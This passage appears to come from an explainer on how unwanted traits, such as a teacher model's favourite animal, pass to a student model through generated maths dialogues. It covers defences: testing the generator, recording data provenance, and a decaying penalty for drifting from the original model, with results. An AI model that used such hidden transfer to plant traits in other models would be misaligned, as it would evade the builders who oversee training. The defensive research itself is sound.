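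If a test finds an unwanted trait, a stricter text filter may not help. Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the generator directly and recording which model produced each piece of data. The builder can then replace the source of the problem or generate the dialogue again without the instruction that caused it.

Changing the training method is another option. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

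total loss = task loss + *λ* × distance from the original model.

The distance compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. The weight *λ* stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The penalty works best early in training, before the model has acquired the trait.

In tests with worked maths problems, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.32 percentage points, and the penalty reduced that increase to 0.85 points. Maths accuracy improved by almost the same amount on average, 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. Paraphrasing the problems often failed to stop the transfer of the preference.

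The penalty's main advantage over testing is that the builder doesn't need to know which trait to look for. But it holds back useful changes as well as unwanted ones. For Llama 3 8B, maths accuracy rose 7.3 points less with the penalty, so a builder would need to check that the model still learns what the dialogue is supposed to teach.
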